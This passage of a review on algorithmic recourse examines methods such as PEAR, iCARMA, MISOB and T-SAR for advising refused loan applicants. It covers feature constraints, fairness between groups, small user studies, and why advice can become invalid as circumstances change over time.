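| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

The exhaustive search found an acceptable plan for only about half of the people who could change two features. iCARMA's validity stayed high, but it sent more and more people towards unusual combinations of feature values that they may be unable to reach. On GiveMeSomeCredit, its validity fell from 88% to 75% when each person could change only a random selection of the four features.

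Soft constraints, in which people only ranked the four features by difficulty, did much less harm and hardly changed validity. The exhaustive search still recommended that between 39% and 49% of people change the feature they had ranked as hardest, depending on how the ranking was converted into costs, compared with 61% when it ignored the rankings. iCARMA reduced this share from 85% to 3–4%, but its share of plausible results fell from 89% to between 53% and 63%.

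If the hardest feature is impossible to change, these people get useless advice that still counts as valid. PEAR's 100% validity on Adult has the same limitation, because its simulated people could make any change the experts had allowed. With hard constraints, the figure would probably have been lower.

### Differences between groups

Constraints may also be more common in some groups than in others. Budde and colleagues ran a simulation in which each person could change only two features. People with a "privileged" profile could mostly change their income and savings, and the others could mostly change the loan's amount and duration. When 90% of white people and 5% of non-white people had the privileged profile, the two groups differed in cost and plausibility, although race affected nothing else in the data. Women faced higher costs than men even without constraints. The constraints widened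 this gap, most of all when the top-earning quarter had the privileged profile. Budde and colleagues invented the profiles, so the gaps don't measure any real disadvantage. But a fairness audit based on the assumption that everyone could change every feature would have missed the effects of the constraints.

De Toni and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in PEAR. Even if it finds the best plan for each person, some groups could always get harder plans than others. They think this may be the most important source of unfairness, and say that nearly all recourse methods share it. The prior may also describe the preferences of less-represented groups poorly. PEAR would then start with worse estimates for members of these groups, who would have to answer more questions to get equally good advice.

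De Toni's later work with Barrainkua and other colleagues changes the classifier itself. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) measures the *social burden* on a group, which is the average cost of recourse for its qualified members, counting zero for those the classifier accepts. Its algorithm, MISOB, retrains the classifier with extra weight on qualified people whose recourse would be costly. In one test on the Adult dataset, MISOB cut the burden on the worst-off racial group from 4.56 to 3.01 without loss of accuracy, but the gap between groups widened from 0.03 to 0.85 because the burden on other groups fell even more.

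## Do people find the dialogue useful, and does the advice stay valid over time?

### A pilot with twelve students

A program supplied all the answers in PEAR's tests. Budde and colleagues also had to invent people's preferences because they had no feedback from real users. Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues, including Lepri and Passerini, tried a related dialogue on people in *Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024).

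They recruited 12 participants, ten women and two men, through a call among local university students. Each participant played two fictional applicants whom a classifier had refused a loan, and used a different interface for each. The *guided* interface showed one plan at a time. The participant rated the plan from "Terrible" to "Great", rated how difficult each change would be, and then accepted the plan or asked for another. The system learned from these ratings. The *exploratory* interface was modelled on GAM Coach (Wang and colleagues, 2023), a browser tool for adjusting recourse plans. It could show several plans at once and let participants set limits on any of 31 changeable features, but it did not learn their preferences.

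Participants scored both interfaces from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as efficiency and ease of use. None of the differences was statistically significant. With 12 people, only a very large difference would have reached significance, so the two interfaces may still differ in quality.

One participant preferred the guided interface because the exploratory one "took too much time and confused me". Another found the exploratory interface more exciting because she "had more control over changing", but Esfahani and colleagues noticed that nobody used this freedom much. Some participants also liked seeing several plans. PEAR would have offered them two to four, so this criticism applies more to the pilot's guided interface than to PEAR.

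Participants in the pilot rated one plan and its features instead of choosing from a set, so the pilot did not test PEAR's own question format. They also had to guess what a fictional applicant would find hard, so the pilot can't show whether the system learned what any real person finds hard. In their preprint, *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), Esfahani and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the students' lack of experience with lending.

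They also report that people who spent longer on the guided interface tended to rate it higher. They give a correlation of 2.6 for attractiveness, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The correlation for dependability is 0.15, which is far too weak to mean anything with 12 people. The correlation for ease of use is 0.73, but this is one of at least ten they examined, and people who found the interface easy may simply have been willing to use it for longer.

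### Choosing between two plans

*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing PEAR's format. The researchers first asked 20 online workers to choose between two plans for each of 20 refused loan applications. In every pair, one plan required smaller changes overall, while the other was easier according to weights the researchers had set for all participants. Participants chose the supposedly easier plan only 36% of the time. Their explanations showed that they disagreed with the weights and with one another. One participant would rather move from a private to a government job than ask for a smaller loan.

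In a second study, with 41 participants, Choudhury and colleagues used each person's choices between pairs of plans to estimate that person's weights. Their final model combines these weights with a limit on how large a change the person would accept in each feature, and it predicted people's choices with 84% accuracy. This is better evidence for PEAR's approach than the pilot, because it shows that a person's choices between plans can reveal what they find hard.

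The limits support Budde and colleagues' objection that PEAR treats every change as possible at some cost. In the first study, some people picked a plan only because the other one required an implausibly large change. But participants in both studies judged plans on a screen, which is much easier than carrying one out.

### Advice for a person and advice for a group

A plan that suits the applicant can still fail if it takes years. De Toni and colleagues study this problem in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* with a *structural causal model*. This is a set of equations that calculate each feature from its direct causes plus a noise term for everything the data leave out, such as talent or luck. In these equations, unlike in PEAR, a degree can itself raise someone's income.

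Suppose, with invented numbers, that income in thousands is 20 + 5 × education level + noise, and that the noise is zero on average. The applicant in the loan example earns 35 at education level 1, so her noise term is 10. She needs a score of 60, counting her income plus 10 times her education level. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, proposed two ways of advising her:

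- *Individual advice* keeps her own noise term. At level 2 she would earn 40 and score 60, so one more level is enough.
- *Subgroup advice* uses the average for people like her. At level 2 they earn 30 and score 50, so she should gain two levels.

Individual advice requires less of her here, but it depends on knowing the equations. Karimi and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee recourse without the true equations.

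De Toni and colleagues model change over time by letting each feature depend on its causes in the present and recent past, plus a new noise term at every time step. They treat an action such as getting a degree as a single change that takes full effect when the person completes it. For their main results, they also assume that the classifier stays the same over time.

They prove that exact individual advice for a later date is impossible unless the future is deterministic. Even someone who knew all the equations could not know a person's noise term three years from now. The proof does not rule out a good estimate. In a simulation with known equations and no trend, advice based on a person's present noise term failed more often as the noise became more variable.

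Subgroup advice does better in a *stationary* world, where the averages, the way values vary and the way they depend on earlier values all stay the same over time. According to De Toni and colleagues, the subgroup advice that is best today will then stay best at any later date, provided the classifier is fixed and never gives two different people the same score. But incomes, prices and interest rates often follow trends, so their averages change.

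One could add a safety margin, for example by telling her to raise her income by $1,000 when $100 would be enough today. De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed margin, some trend makes it insufficient. Their proof constructs a trend that, from a certain date, cancels exactly what the plan gained. This is a worst case, and a margin may be enough if the trend is slow.

### How a trend defeats a plan

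De Toni and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single feature, *X*, which one can think of as a measure of financial health:

*X* now = *α* × previous *X* − *c* × time step + noise

Let *α* be 0.5 and *c* be 1, with noise that averages zero and a starting value of 0. The classifier approves anyone whose *βX* is at least 0, where *β* is positive, so she needs an *X* of at least 0.

| Time step | Expected *X* if she does nothing | Change she needs |
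|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 × (−1) − 2 = −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 × (−2.5) − 3 = −4.25 | 4.25 |

If the lender tells her to improve by 1 and she takes until step 3 to do it, her expected *X* is −3.25 and she will probably be refused again. A safety margin of 2 would have protected her at step 2 but not at step 3.

The same formula shows that the result about stationary worlds needs a qualification. When *c* is 0, there is no trend and the process is stationary. An applicant who starts at −8 then has an expected *X* of −4 after one step, −2 after two and −1 after three, because unusual values drift back towards the average. Advice to improve by 4 would still work at step 3, but it would no longer be optimal, since an improvement of 1 would be enough. De Toni and colleagues' proof compares averages for the whole population, which do not change, so it does not account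 for the drift of a person whose starting point is known.

### New advice later, or a promise now?

De Toni and colleagues call it "simply not possible" for her to solve this by asking for new advice, because the new plan would also take time and the world would keep changing. She might finish a degree, be refused, and learn that she must now raise her income by 10%, with no assurance that this will be enough by the time she has done it.

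This is a good argument against relying on new advice alone, but "not possible" is too strong. If the next change takes a month and the trend is slow, new advice will usually work. She could also get a forecast at the start and revise the plan along the way. De Toni and colleagues mention methods that plan a sequence of decisions as a possible extension.

The lender would not solve the problem by promising to honour its advice for, say, three years. A promise to keep the same classifier would protect the applicant only against changes to the classifier. In the example above, the classifier never changes, and she fails because her own figures get worse. A promise to approve her once her data reach stated values would also be insufficient, because those values may have become harder to reach.

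To guarantee its advice, a lender would have to promise to approve an applicant once she has completed the stated actions, whatever else has happened. The lender would then bear the risk that her circumstances change. In De Toni and colleagues' model, the link between people's data and their chance of repaying stays the same, so an applicant whose income has fallen is less likely to repay. The lender would therefore sometimes have to grant loans that people can't afford, which could harm the borrowers too. To make such a promise responsibly, the lender would have to forecast how applicants' circumstances will change. But it has more data for this than they do, and it would lose money if it forecast badly.

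### How T-SAR works

T-SAR, De Toni and colleagues' own solution, produces subgroup advice for a stated later date. It needs a forecasting model, which they train on records of how people's features changed in the past. The method then works as follows:

1. Use the forecasting model to draw a sample of states the person might be in at that date. The tests used 20.
2. Find the state in which the current version of the advice works worst.
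3. Adjust the advice so that it works better there, while keeping the changes small.
4. Repeat until the advice works in every sampled state or stops improving, giving less and less weight to cost.

In the example, her expected *X* at step 3 is −4.25. If the sampled values ranged from −5.5 to −3, T-SAR would look for a change of 5.5. The margin therefore depends on how uncertain her future *X* is, whereas a fixed margin is the same for everyone.

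Unlike FARE and PEAR, T-SAR can't handle a black box, for the same reason as the method of Ramakrishnan and colleagues. It also measures effort by the size of the changes, without asking the person what she finds hard. Like FARE, it assumes that she makes each change exactly as advised. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In its model, small errors build up with every action, so longer plans need larger margins.

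### What the tests found

De Toni and colleagues compared T-SAR with six alternatives: individual advice, subgroup advice and advice that ignores causal links, each with a small and a large safety margin. They used three datasets: Adult, a partly artificial loan dataset called Loan, and COMPAS, which concerns predictions of reoffending. The forecasting model learned from time steps 0 to 50. The table shows validity at later steps for T-SAR and for whichever alternative did best at that step, as averages over ten runs with standard deviations after the ±.

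| Dataset | Method | Step 50 | Step 60 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | T-SAR | 98% ± 1 | 95% ± 2 | 96% ± 2 |
| Adult | Best alternative | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| COMPAS | T-SAR | 100% ± 0 | 100% ± 0 | 78% ± 17 |
| COMPAS | Best alternative | 100% | 94% | 87% |
| Loan | T-SAR | 82% ± 6 | 89% ± 20 | 72% ± 41 |
| Loan | Best alternative | 92% | 65% | 39% |

The strongest evidence for T-SAR comes from the Loan dataset. The three alternatives that reached 92% at step 50 fell to between 13% and 24% at step 100. People's incomes trended downward in this dataset, and T-SAR's advice included raising income, which the other methods tended to leave out.

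But T-SAR's results varied widely around the 72% average. A standard deviation of 41 points is close to the largest possible for that average, so T-SAR must have worked for nearly everyone in some runs and for hardly anyone in others. An applicant could not tell whether she had received a good forecast or a bad one. T-SAR also did worse than several alternatives at step 50, before their advice had had time to go out of date.

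On Adult, ordinary subgroup advice with a small safety margin had slightly higher validity at step 100 than T-SAR's forecast-based advice. T-SAR's advice took less effort to follow, since it involved changing only working hours, while the subgroup advice also involved getting more education. On the other datasets, T-SAR's plans tended to require more effort than the alternatives.

On COMPAS, T-SAR fell behind at step 100 because the forecasting model underestimated the trend. When De Toni and colleagues replaced it with a perfect one, T-SAR reached 100% at every step on both COMPAS and Loan. The method therefore works if the forecast is right, but such a forecast is hard to get. COMPAS is in any case a strange test of recourse, because the only feature treated as changeable was the number of previous offences, which people cannot actually reduce.

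De Toni and colleagues also created the trends themselves by combining a steady change with a repeating wave. All the trends made approval harder. If conditions had improved, ordinary advice would have remained valid but required more change than necessary. The time steps don't correspond to months or years, so a lender can't use the results to estimate how long its advice will stay valid.

De Toni and colleagues had little choice but to use simulated data, because banks rarely publish records of people who apply again after a refusal. They suggest extending a rule in the EU's Digital Services Act that gives approved researchers access to data from large online platforms. T-SAR would need a lot of data on repeat applicants. In the tests, its forecasting model learned from 2,000 simulated people observed at every step, and few lenders can have such complete records of the people they turned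 away.

### When only some of a person's luck changes

In De Toni and colleagues' model, the noise is new at every step, and the past matters only through earlier values of the features. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, instead divide the noise, or hidden factors, into a part that stays with the person and a part that is drawn again after she acts.

In their example, a student scores 0 in an exam with a pass mark of 1. Attending office hours would add 1 to her score, so she would get exactly 1 and pass at the next attempt if all the hidden factors stayed the same. Her ability does stay the same, but her sleep and stress may differ, so her chance of passing is 50%. That figure would be much higher if her teachers knew that she was able and had merely slept badly.

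Exact individual advice is still impossible here, but her first result helps to predict her second. How much it helps depends on how far her hidden factors persist, which a lender can't learn from ordinary data with one record per person. Plečko and colleagues therefore distinguish three situations. If the hidden factors have the same distribution before and after people act, a lender with only ordinary data can try different assumptions about persistence and see how the chance of approval changes. If it also has some records of the same people before and after they act, it can estimate the persistence. If the distribution changes, for instance because people do better the second time they take a test, it needs many such records.

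Plečko and colleagues used data on 10,459 applicants for home-equity credit, but they had to simulate people's records after they had acted. In one test, they made everyone's luck improve after they acted. The method that learned directly from the before-and-after records predicted outcomes better than the one that assumed a stable distribution.

Another difficulty is that real records would cover only the people who acted on the advice and applied again. Plečko and colleagues can correct for this if the recorded features explain who returns, but they leave cases where hidden factors matter to future work. If the people who return are mostly those with more determination or more help from their families, a lender that learned from their records would overestimate how well the same plan would work for everyone else.
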